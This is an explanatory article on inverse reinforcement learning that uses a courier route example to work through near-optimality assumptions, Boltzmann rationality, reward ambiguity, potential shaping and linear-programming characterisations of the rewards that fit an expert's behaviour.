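# Inverse reinforcement learning when the demonstrator is assumed to be near-optimal

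## Inferring goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from how it behaves. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward, a number that scores each thing the agent might do, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. IRL reverses this older problem by starting with observed behaviour and inferring the reward. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) follows the field's convention of calling the observed person or agent the "expert" and the observing system the "learner".

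People want to solve this problem mostly because rewards are hard to write by hand. Chess is an easy case, as Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, because the reward can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. For driving, a designer would have to list everything a good driver attends to and decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign, an example from The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Many people drive well without being able to state those weights. IRL is an attempt to infer the weights from recordings of their driving, which are easy to get.

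### States, actions and reward

Most of this work models the expert's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a series of choices where each choice affects the next. For a courier crossing a town by bicycle, the states are the situations the courier can be in, such as being at a particular junction. The actions are the turns available there. The dynamics are the probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$ that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A left turn usually leads to the next street on the left, but occasionally a barrier sends the courier back. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the courier got there. The reward $r(s,a)$ is the score for taking action $a$ in state $s$. A discount factor $\gamma$, normally between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts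 as 8.1.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the total discounted reward that an agent following it can expect:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher return from any state. To find one, it helps to score single actions. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ now and acting optimally ever after. Then

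$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

and an optimal policy is one that always picks an action with the highest $Q^*$ in the current state. When the MDP is small and all of its parts are known, dynamic programming solves this equation directly. Reinforcement learning is for the cases where the MDP is too large for that or where some part of it is unknown.

The second term of the equation complicates the inverse problem because an action can be worth taking for where it leads, even if its own reward is poor. For example, a courier who turns away from the delivery address may be heading for the only bridge. So the learner cannot infer the reward from each action alone and must also know or estimate the dynamics.

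### The inverse problem

In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner has an MDP's states, actions, dynamics and discount factor, but not its reward. It must find a reward that accounts for the expert's behaviour. Sometimes the learner has the expert's whole policy, but more often it has only a set of trajectories, which record the states the expert passed through and the actions the expert took in them.

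The space of possible rewards is enormous, so the learner usually assumes some structure. A common choice is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable quantities such as speed or distance from the kerb:

$$r(s,a) = w_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s,a)$$

Here the learner knows the features $\phi$ and has to find the weights $w$. Arora and Doshi describe an early application in which researchers used recordings of an expert pilot to learn preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight, then trained a remote-controlled helicopter on the resulting reward until it could perform advanced manoeuvres. Rawat and Rust describe a much larger 2024 project on Google Maps, which fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. Routes recommended using that reward were 16 to 24% better on the project's measure of quality.

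A much smaller route problem is enough to show most of the theory. Suppose a courier can reach an address in three ways. The numbers are made up.

| Route | Minutes | Units of mud |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 2 |
| C | 12 | 3 |

The cost of a route to the courier is

$$\text{cost} = t \times \text{minutes} + m \times \text{mud}$$

where $t$ and $m$ are weights that say how much the courier minds time and mud. Neither weight is negative, and $t + m = 1$. The second condition only fixes the scale, since doubling both weights would double every cost and leave the order of the routes alone. The reward is the cost with a minus sign in front. There is a single decision and no uncertainty about where a route ends, so the return of a route is just its reward. The learner knows the table and the form of the cost, and does not know $t$ or $m$. It sees the courier take route A.

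### Where the problem came from

The idea of inferring goals from behaviour predates the term "inverse reinforcement learning" (IRL). In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman studied systems whose state changes linearly and whose costs are quadratic, and asked when a given linear control rule is optimal for some such cost. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (2020) credits him with the necessary and sufficient condition, and traces the field of inverse optimal control to that result. According to *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Adams, Cody and Beling, 2022), control theorists long cared more about whether a system was stable than whether it was optimal, and they worked from a mathematical stand-in for the value function, while IRL researchers worked from demonstrations. In 2012 one group began using observed trajectories in place of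 a known control rule, and Adams and colleagues regard the two fields as practically interchangeable from then on. Other authors still define inverse optimal control more narrowly.

Economists independently developed a similar approach, which they call dynamic discrete choice. In 1987, Rust extended an existing model of one-off choices to sequences of choices in an MDP and used it to estimate people's preferences from their behaviour. Rawat and Rust survey this work alongside IRL and find the mathematics very similar.

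Stuart Russell introduced the problem to machine learning in 1998, under its present name. As Adams and colleagues restate it, the task is to find the reward that an agent is optimising, given its behaviour over time and in varying circumstances, measurements of the information reaching it, and a model of its environment. Russell offered no algorithm, but in 2000 he and Andrew Ng published three in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Two need the expert's complete policy, while the third needs only trajectories, which Ng and Russell thought the more realistic case. The uses they had in mind were learning a skill from someone who has it and finding out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. They also stated the assumption that the observed behaviour is optimal, which most later work kept or tried to loosen.

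### Why behaviour is not enough

The assumption that the demonstrator is near-optimal can be weakened or replaced, but inverse reinforcement learning always needs some assumption about how the behaviour relates to the reward. Better methods would not remove this need, because without such an assumption the behaviour carries no information about the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this by splitting the expert into a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward into a policy. A perfectly rational expert has a planner that outputs the optimal policy, while a forgetful or impulsive expert has a different planner. The learner sees only the policy $\pi = p(R)$ and tries to recover $R$.

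Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line. Let the planner be the one that outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward is. In the courier's case this is someone who takes route A out of pure habit, and then $t$ and $m$ could be anything. Armstrong and Mindermann also construct three particular explanations that fit any policy whatever:

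- The expert wants nothing (the reward is zero everywhere) and follows the policy regardless.
- The expert gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what it does and 0 for anything else, and greedily takes the best immediate reward.
- The expert has the reverse of that reward, and always picks the worst option by its own lights.

All of these predict the behaviour perfectly, so the learner cannot tell them apart by watching for longer, and watching in other environments may not help either. This makes the problem worse than ordinary reward ambiguity, where one policy can be optimal under many different rewards. The learner can at least narrow down that ambiguity by observing an optimal expert under different dynamics.

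Preferring simple explanations does not help the learner rule out silly ones, because the silly ones are very simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward together, and argue that the degenerate pairs are among the shortest that fit. A sensible account of a human being, with all the usual biases, takes a longer program. Reversing both the reward and the planner in that account gives an equally good fit at about the same length. This argument is less conclusive than the theorem, because program length depends on the programming language. As they acknowledge, one could design a language to favour the right answer, but that would require knowing the right answer already.

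In practice, a learner that acts on a wrong reward could have large regret, which is the return it loses under the true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that if any reward is possible, then for every policy the learner could adopt, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" without a further premise. Here the premise is what they call a normative assumption, a claim about the reward or the planner that the learner cannot get from the data. The courier example already contains one, the requirement that $t$ and $m$ be non-negative. This rules out a courier who enjoys mud, and no amount of watching would have justified it. It does not rule out a courier who acts from habit, so the learner still needs an assumption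 about the planner. People evidently make such assumptions about each other all the time, and they often agree on who is behaving irrationally. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as a sign that humans share the assumptions.

Researchers call the assumption about the planner a behavioural model. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) treats an IRL problem as incompletely stated without one. In the simplest model, the expert takes an action with the highest $Q^*$ under the true reward in every state. Most of the alternatives in use relax this by letting the expert make mistakes while still favouring better actions over worse ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that any such model is strictly true of people. They say that a full account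 of how human preferences produce human behaviour would settle many of the main questions of psychology and decision science. The models in use are much simpler than such an account, so each is wrong to some degree.

### What the reward is for

How much the error matters depends on what the learner wants the reward for, and researchers want it for quite different purposes.

Some people use IRL to explain the expert's behaviour. A biologist may want to know what an animal is after, and a company may want to know what its customers prefer. Ramachandran and Amir, who introduced a Bayesian form of IRL in 2007, describe these as cases where knowing the reward is a goal in itself. Skalse and Abate, who write mainly about this use, stress that the inferred reward must then match the expert's real preferences as faithfully as possible. For the courier, that means finding out how much mud the courier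 would accept to save a minute. Success is hard to check because the true reward is usually unknown. Arora and Doshi warn against measuring the distance between the true and inferred rewards even when the true one is known, because rescaling a reward changes its numbers without changing what is optimal, while a small difference in a few states can change the behaviour a lot.

Others only want to perform as well as the expert, a less demanding goal called apprenticeship learning. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), gave an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert's, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never find that reward. In the simplest cases the learner doesn't need a reward at all. If it faces the same three routes as the courier, it can take route A and do exactly as well as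 the courier did, whatever $t$ and $m$ are. Rawat and Rust point out that copying actions by supervised learning doesn't require assuming that the actions were optimal. To infer what the expert prefers, however, the learner needs an assumption about how well the expert chooses. That assumption is also relevant to whether matching the expert is worthwhile.

The remaining purpose is to act well where the expert's behaviour cannot be copied, because the environment has changed or the learner's abilities differ from the expert's. Economists have long had this use in mind. Denmark taxes new cars very heavily and has hardly varied the tax, so past behaviour gives little direct evidence of what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study that estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed how the same owners would behave under different taxes. It found that lowering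 the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol could leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

Ng and Russell called the reward the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", and there is some experimental support for this. Adams and colleagues report a 2013 comparison in which learning the policy directly often did better than IRL while the dynamics stayed fixed, but IRL did clearly better once the experimenters disturbed them. Adams and colleagues also call the learned reward independent of the dynamics, which is too strong. The description is fair for the expert's true reward, but the learner has only a reward that fits the behaviour it saw. Rawat and Rust show that two rewards that fit the same behaviour equally well can lead to different actions once the dynamics change.

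In the courier example, the change could be a flood that closes route A. A learner that only copies the courier would then have no demonstrated route to follow, but one that has estimated $t$ and $m$ could still compare B with C.

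## Stating how close to optimal the expert is

Researchers have used several formulas to express the assumption about how well the expert chooses. The choice of formula matters because different formulas lead to different rewards even when the behaviour is the same, as Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) point out in *Reward Compatibility*.

Most of the formulas use the suboptimality gap, $J^*(r) - J^{\pi_E}(r)$, which is the best achievable return minus the return of the expert's policy $\pi_E$, both under the same reward function $r$. Here $J^{\pi}(r)$ is the return of policy $\pi$, averaged over the states where the expert might start, and $J^*(r)$ is the highest return of any policy, so the gap is never negative.

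Suppose the courier's true weights are $t = 0.25$ and $m = 0.75$. Route A then costs 2.5, route B costs 3 and route C costs 5.25. So A is the best route, B is worse by 0.5 and C is worse by 2.75.

### Bounds on the gap

Exact optimality requires a gap of zero under the true reward:

$$J^{\pi_E}(r) = J^*(r)$$

Under this assumption the courier always takes A. In longer problems, it also matters which states the condition covers. Many earlier papers require the expert to act optimally in every state. Lazzati and colleagues require only that the expert achieve the best possible return from the start, so an expert that would choose badly at a junction it never reaches still counts as optimal.

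The assumption that the expert is exactly optimal is brittle. Lazzati and colleagues give the example of someone who picks a muffin over a cake and a soup. If the cake has a reward of 1, the choice violates the assumption whether the muffin has a reward of 0.99 or 0. Both values count as equally wrong, although 0.99 very nearly explains the choice.

An expert is near-optimal, or ε-optimal, if the gap is at most some number $\varepsilon$:

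$$J^*(r) - J^{\pi_E}(r) \le \varepsilon$$

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses this version, with a separate $\varepsilon$ for each of several experts. The bound limits only the average loss, so it doesn't specify which mistakes the expert makes. With $\varepsilon = 0.275$, the courier could take B on 55% of trips or C on 10%, and A on the rest. Either habit loses exactly 0.275 on average.

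Averaging can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose that one morning in 100 the courier starts from the far side of the river, and then picks a route that costs 5 more than the best one. If the courier chooses perfectly on other mornings, the average gap is only 0.05. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, use a stricter condition that bounds the gap in every state:

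$$\max_s \big[ V^*(s) - V^{\pi_E}(s) \big] \le \xi$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the best return from state $s$, and $\xi$ would have to be at least 5 for this courier. Poiani and colleagues assume that the learner also observes an optimal expert, whose policy achieves $V^*$. They have in mind settings such as a racing team, which can watch its professionals as well as its test drivers and juniors. A bound on the gap in every state implies the same bound on the average gap over starting states, but an average gap of $\varepsilon$ allows a gap of up to $\varepsilon/q$ in a state where the expert starts with probability $q$.

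Lazzati and colleagues also consider an expert whose gap lies in a known range:

$$L \le J^*(r) - J^{\pi_E}(r) \le U$$

With $L = 0$ this is ordinary near-optimality, and with $L = U = 0$ it is exact optimality. A positive $L$ adds the claim that the expert does worse than the best policy. This rules out every reward that would make the expert's policy optimal, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all policies optimal. A positive $L$ might suit a junior driver whom the team knows to be well short of the best possible performance.

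Abbeel and Ng assume much less. Their expert is "trying (without necessarily succeeding)" to maximise a weighted sum of known features, and they don't bound how far the expert falls short. They don't need a bound because their algorithm compares the learner with the expert, not with the best policy. Their guarantee doesn't even require the expert to be trying, since it holds for every reward of the form they allow. But a learner who matches a bad courier will be about as bad as the courier. They also use $\varepsilon$, but for the amount by which the learner may fall short of the expert.

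### Boltzmann rationality

None of these bounds gives the probability of a particular action. A Boltzmann-rational expert, named after a distribution from physics, chooses better actions exponentially more often:

$$\pi_E(a|s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

At $\beta = 0$ the expert chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the probability that it chooses the best action approaches 1. If one action's return is one unit higher than another's, the expert is $e^{\beta}$ times as likely to take it. Ramachandran and Amir use this formula in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and describe $\beta$ as their degree of confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. They also assume the expert's policy doesn't change over time, which lets them treat each observed choice as separate evidence about the reward.

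A Boltzmann-rational expert is automatically near-optimal. Take a single choice among $n$ options with returns $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and let $p_i = e^{\beta x_i}/Z$ be the probability of option $i$, where $Z$ is the sum of all the $e^{\beta x_j}$. Taking logarithms gives $x_i = (\ln p_i + \ln Z)/\beta$. The expert's average return is therefore

$$\sum_i p_i x_i = \frac{\ln Z}{\beta} - \frac{H}{\beta}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

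$H$ is the entropy of the choice. It is zero if the expert always picks the same option, and reaches its maximum of $\ln n$ if all options are equally likely. Since $Z$ includes the term for the best option, $(\ln Z)/\beta$ is at least $x_{\max}$, the best return. It follows that

$$x_{\max} - \sum_i p_i x_i \;\le\; \frac{H}{\beta} \;\le\; \frac{\ln n}{\beta}$$

With three routes and $\beta = 4$, the courier loses at most $(\ln 3)/4$, or about 0.275, on average. Under the weights above, the courier takes A on 88% of trips, B on 12%, and C about once in 68,000 trips, for an average loss of 0.06. The bound is fairly loose, because the average loss can't exceed about 0.12 for any three routes at this $\beta$.

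A courier who takes C on one trip in ten satisfies the ε-bound with $\varepsilon = 0.275$, but at $\beta = 4$ such a large mistake almost never happens. If the learner assumes $\beta = 4$ and sees the courier take C even once, it has strong evidence against these weights, whereas a learner that assumes only the ε-bound can't conclude much from a single trip. Assuming $\beta$ lets the learner infer more from each observation, but the inference is more likely to be wrong if the expert's mistakes don't follow the formula.

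For example, suppose the courier always takes B out of habit, perhaps after misjudging the mud years ago. The gap is 0.5 on every trip, so the courier is near-optimal with $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Under the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 4$ and the same weights, the probability of ten trips in a row by B is below one in a billion, so the learner would infer that the courier prefers B.

In a sequence of choices, the average loss from each choice is still at most $(\ln n)/\beta$, compared with acting optimally from that point on. The discount weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the total gap is at most $(\ln n)/(\beta(1-\gamma))$. This bound holds from every state, so it is the kind that Poiani and colleagues use. With three actions, $\beta = 4$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is about 2.75.

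There is something odd about using $Q^*$ in the formula, because $Q^*$ is the return from acting perfectly after the current step, while the expert in this model will go on making mistakes. A common variant replaces it with a "soft" version:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \sum_{a} e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

This is the maximum causal entropy model, which describes an expert who maximises reward plus a bonus for varied choices, equal to the entropy of each choice divided by $\beta$. The expert's gap obeys the same bound. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called this model the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

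The randomness in this model need not come from mistakes. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the model is equivalent to the dynamic discrete choice model from economics. In that model the person always picks the best option, but part of the reward is a random term that the person sees and the observer doesn't. Perhaps the courier takes B on mornings when a parcel is urgent. Both explanations give identical probabilities, so no record of the courier's trips could show which is right. A low $\beta$ may therefore mean that the expert is careless or that the learner lacks information the expert has.

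### Whole trajectories

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the exponential formula to complete trajectories. When the dynamics involve no chance, the probability of a trajectory $\zeta$ is

$$P(\zeta) = \frac{1}{Z} e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}$$

where $f_\zeta$ adds up the features along the trajectory and $\theta$ holds the reward weights. Equally good trajectories are equally likely, and better ones are exponentially more likely. There is no separate $\beta$, because larger weights have the same effect. Ziebart and colleagues derive the formula from a principle for choosing among the distributions that match the observed features, which belongs with the methods for selecting a reward.

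Ziebart and colleagues compare the trajectory model with the action-by-action formula on three equally good paths between two points, where two of the paths share their first step. If the expert chooses one action at a time by $Q^*$, the two possible first steps have equal value, so each gets half the probability. The path with its own first step gets 50%, and the other two get 25% each. The trajectory model gives each path a third. They regard the uneven split as a defect, since equally good paths should not differ in probability just because of where they branch. Their model also predicted the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers slightly better, matching 79% of the distance, compared with 77% for the action-by-action model. The soft version of $Q$ also gives each path a third, because a step that leaves two good paths open gets extra value.

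Counting every path equally distorts predictions when some paths are nearly the same. *LESS is More* (2020) treats this as a general side-effect of Boltzmann models and illustrates it with two equally good ways to reach a goal, one on the left and one on the right. Adding two near-copies of the right-hand path raises the predicted chance of going right from one half to three quarters, although the person has gained no real alternative. The $n$ in $(\ln n)/\beta$ has the same problem because it depends on what the modeller counts as a separate option.

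Random dynamics create a further difference. Ziebart and colleagues handle them with an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour. It weights an action by the average of $e^{\text{return}}$ over its outcomes, which makes risky actions more likely. For example, if one action always returns 0 and another returns 2 or −2 with equal probability, the action-by-action formula makes them equally likely because their average returns are equal, but the approximation gives the risky action a probability of 79%. The maximum causal entropy model avoids this by averaging over the outcomes before taking the exponential.

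### The scale of the reward

Exact optimality does not depend on the units of the reward, but the other versions do, so a value of $\varepsilon$ or $\beta$ has meaning only for a fixed reward scale. If the courier's weights added up to 100 instead of 1, taking B would lose 50 instead of 0.5, and $\varepsilon = 0.275$ would allow only near-perfect choices. In the Boltzmann formula, $\beta$ appears only multiplied by $Q^*$. Multiplying the reward by 100 and dividing $\beta$ by 100 therefore gives the same behaviour, and more data cannot help the learner distinguish the original reward and $\beta$ from the rescaled ones.

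Papers fix it differently, so their numbers are not comparable:

| Work | Allowed rewards | How return adds up | Gap can be at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 0 or more, summing to 1 over all state-action pairs | discounted average | 1 |
| Poiani and colleagues | 0 to 1 | discounted total | $1/(1-\gamma)$ |
| Lazzati and colleagues | −1 to 1 | total over $H$ steps | $2H$ |

A gap of 0.5 is half the maximum in Kim and colleagues' setting, but a twentieth of the maximum in Poiani and colleagues' setting when $\gamma = 0.9$.

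A range such as 0 to 1 limits how large rewards can be but not how small, so the learner can make every policy ε-optimal by dividing any reward by a large enough number. Requiring rewards to sum to 1 prevents this, but the learner can still shrink every difference between policies by mixing the reward with a flat one, equal everywhere, which keeps the sum at 1. The courier's condition $t + m = 1$ works better because there is no flat reward to mix in. Route C is at least 2.67 worse than the best route whatever the weights are, so $\varepsilon = 0.275$ always rules out a courier who takes C every day.

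### Where a value could come from

The designer cannot measure $\varepsilon$ directly, because the gap depends on the unknown true reward. Poiani and colleagues assume that the designer already knows a bound on it, and so do Kim and colleagues in their theory. When the bound is unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning it. The designer starts with a large value and gradually lowers it, checking how well the results hold up on validation data and whether the constraints can still be met. Kim and colleagues list the lack of a more principled method as a limitation.

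For some experts, a bound follows from how they make decisions. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a program finds the best plan for the next $k$ steps and follows it. Whatever it does afterwards, it falls short of the optimal return by at most $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$, which is about 0.05 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and $k = 50$. This holds for every reward in the range, so the designer doesn't need to know the true one. There is no such guarantee for people. A racing team could use lap times to estimate how far a driver is from optimal, but only by assuming that the driver cares mostly about lap time.

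Once the scale is fixed, repeated choices carry some information about $\beta$. Suppose the courier takes A about 7.4 times as often as B. That fits $t = 0.25$ with $\beta = 4$ and $t = 0$ with $\beta = 1$ equally well. But the courier would take route C on about 4% of trips in the second case and practically never in the first, so a hundred trips without C would be good evidence for the higher $\beta$. The learner could also estimate $\beta$ on a task where the reward is known and reuse it, if the expert is equally careful on both tasks.

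### Which version suits which expert

Exact optimality holds for a program that has solved a small MDP by dynamic programming. If training stopped early, an ε-bound on suboptimality is safer. The soft Boltzmann formula is exact for a policy trained to convergence with the matching entropy bonus.

The Boltzmann formula can also be useful when it does not describe how the expert chooses. Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on two kinds of simulated expert, neither of which followed the formula. One learned by trial and error and stopped a little short of the optimum, while the other maximised reward over a slightly shortened horizon. The method still recovered rewards much closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did.

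For a skilled operator, such as a pilot or a professional driver, a small average gap is plausible in ordinary conditions. A small gap in every state is a much stronger claim, and is hard to believe unless the operator has also trained for emergencies. A high $\beta$ suits occasional slips but not a bad technique the operator uses every time.

It is harder to say how close to optimal other people are. Lazzati and colleagues note that human rationality is limited and that people may be unable to solve the task they are demonstrating. A large enough $\varepsilon$ can allow for this, but it also leaves many more rewards possible. People also improve with practice, which conflicts with the assumption of a fixed policy. Giles and Chan (2020) set out to relax that assumption in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*. For a courier new to the town, an $\varepsilon$ large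 enough for the first week would be larger than necessary by the tenth, and a single $\beta$ would be too high at the start and too low at the end.

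## Finding every reward that fits the expert

Observed behaviour usually fits many rewards, so it makes sense to describe all of them before choosing one. The feasible reward set contains every reward under which the expert meets the stated assumption, either exact optimality or suboptimality of at most $\varepsilon$. If the assumption holds, this set contains the expert's true reward.

### Ng and Russell's condition

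In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell described the set of rewards that fit an exactly optimal expert who always takes the same action in a given state. They let the reward depend only on the state, so it is a list $R$ with one number per state. For brevity, $a_1$ denotes the expert's action in every state, even if that action is a left turn at one junction and a right turn at the next.

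Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition from the equation for $Q^*$. Let $P_{a_1}$ be the table of probabilities for moving from each state to each other state under the expert's action, and let $P_a$ be the same table for some other action $a$. The expert's return $V$ from each state is the reward there plus the discounted return from wherever the expert goes next:

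$$V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$$

The expert is optimal exactly when it could never gain by taking another action for one step and then going back to its usual policy. Checking single steps is enough, because if no such swap helps, the expert's own returns solve the equation for $Q^*$, which has only one solution. The condition is therefore

$$R + \gamma P_{a_1} V \succeq R + \gamma P_a V$$

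for every other action $a$, where $\succeq$ means that the inequality holds in every state. $R$ appears on both sides and cancels. Substituting for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's result:

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0$$

For example, suppose a town has only a west side and an east side, and at each step the courier can stay or cross the river. If the courier always heads east and stays there, the condition reduces to $R_{\text{east}} \ge R_{\text{west}}$. Rewards of 5 in the east and 1 in the west satisfy it, but so do −1 and −100, or 3 and 3.

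A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the condition, because multiplying a matrix by zero gives zero. Any other constant reward does too, since the agent collects the same amount wherever it goes. Multiplying a fitting reward by a positive number or adding two fitting rewards gives another fitting reward. More demonstrations can't remove any of these solutions, because the condition already uses the expert's whole policy.

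### What every fitting reward looks like

Ng and Russell's condition lets the learner check a reward, but it doesn't show directly what the fitting rewards have in common. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, gave a formula that generates all of them, including rewards that depend on the action. A reward makes the expert optimal in every state if and only if it has the form

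$$r(s,a) = -\zeta(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}[\pi_E(a|s)=0] \;+\; V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

for some numbers $\zeta(s,a) \ge 0$ and some function $V$ of the state. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

The formula follows from a rearrangement. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ once and then following the expert. By definition, $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a) V(s')$, where $V$ is the expert's return. Solving for the reward gives

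$$r(s,a) = \big[Q(s,a) - V(s)\big] + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

The bracket is the advantage of action $a$, meaning how much the expert would gain by taking it for one step. An optimal expert can't gain by switching actions, so the bracket is zero for the actions it takes and $-\zeta \le 0$ for the others.

The $\zeta$ term is a penalty on actions the expert doesn't take. It depends on the expert's policy but not on the dynamics, and its size is the return the expert would lose by taking the action once. If every penalty is above zero, the expert's policy is the only optimal one.

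The terms containing $V$ are potential shaping, which depends on the dynamics but not on what the expert does. Shaping is usually written with a potential $\Phi = -V$, a number attached to each state. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward. Suppose the potential is 10 on a bridge and 0 everywhere else, with $\gamma = 0.9$. A courier who rides onto the bridge gets an extra 9 and loses 10 on leaving. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 9 and the two amounts cancel. The same happens along any route, since the potential gained on entering each state is lost on leaving it. Overall, shaping subtracts $\Phi(s_0)$, the potential of the starting state, from the return of every policy, so it can't change which policy is best.

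Ng and colleagues proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that shaping preserves the optimal policy. They also showed that shaping and multiplying the reward by a positive number are the only changes that are safe without further assumptions about the MDP. In a particular MDP, other changes are also safe, such as doubling the penalty on a turn that is already a bad idea. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result by describing all the changes that preserve optimal policies. The cancellation requires the dynamics in the formula to be the real ones, which matters when the learner has to act in a different environment.

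Counting the free numbers shows how severe reward ambiguity is. With 100 states and four actions, a reward consists of 400 numbers. If the expert takes one action per state, the formula has 100 free values of $V$ and 300 penalties, also 400 in total. Watching the expert reveals only the sign of the 300 penalties. Metelli and colleagues similarly explain that seeing an optimal expert take an action shows that the action is optimal, but not how much worse the others are.

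A Boltzmann-rational expert reveals much more, because it takes bad actions at a rate that depends on how bad they are. Under the soft version of the model, the rewards that fit are

$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \pi_E(a|s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

If the learner knows $\beta$, the expert's choice probabilities fix the first term, and only the 100 values of $V$ remain free. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch characterise the set of rewards that fit the expert and show that the learner can recover the reward up to a constant by watching the same kind of expert under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. These results hold only if the expert's mistakes follow the formula.

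### Allowing for a gap

To allow for a near-optimal expert, it helps to describe the expert by its occupancy measure, which is how often it visits each state-action pair, with later visits counting for less:

$$d_E(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}[s_t = s, a_t = a]\Big]$$

These numbers add up to 1, and the expert's return is the average reward under them, $\sum_{s,a} d_E(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. This is the discounted total multiplied by $1-\gamma$, the scale that Kim and colleagues use. On that scale, they show that a reward makes the expert $\varepsilon$-optimal if and only if there are numbers $v(s)$ that satisfy

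$$v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,v(s') \;\ge\; r(s,a) \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s \mu(s)\,v(s) \;-\; \sum_{s,a} d_E(s,a)\,r(s,a) \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$. The first line forces $v(s)$ to be at least the best return from each state, because it must cover the reward of any action plus whatever can follow. The left side of the second line is then at least as large as the expert's gap, so the gap can't exceed $\varepsilon$. In the other direction, if the gap really is at most $\varepsilon$, setting $v$ equal to the best return from each state satisfies both lines.

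The left side of the second line must equal zero if the expert is exactly optimal, and be at most $\varepsilon$ if the expert is near-optimal. The other constraints are the same in both cases. The learner knows or estimates $p$, $\mu$, $\gamma$ and $d_E$, so both lines are linear in the unknowns $r$ and $v$. Standard linear programming software can therefore check whether a reward fits, or find the fitting reward that maximises some linear score.

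The linear program and the decomposition are closely related. If $\zeta(s,a)$ now stands for the amount by which the left side of the first line exceeds the right, the second line becomes

$$\sum_{s,a} d_E(s,a)\,\zeta(s,a) \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

A near-optimal expert may take penalised actions as long as its average penalty is at most $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon = 0$, it may take only unpenalised actions.

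States the expert never visits have $d_E = 0$, so their penalties don't count. The set therefore includes some rewards that requiring optimality in every state would exclude. A learner that trains on one of these rewards may act differently than the expert would in those states. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, explain that this does no harm because the learner never reaches them either, although different dynamics or a different starting point could change that.

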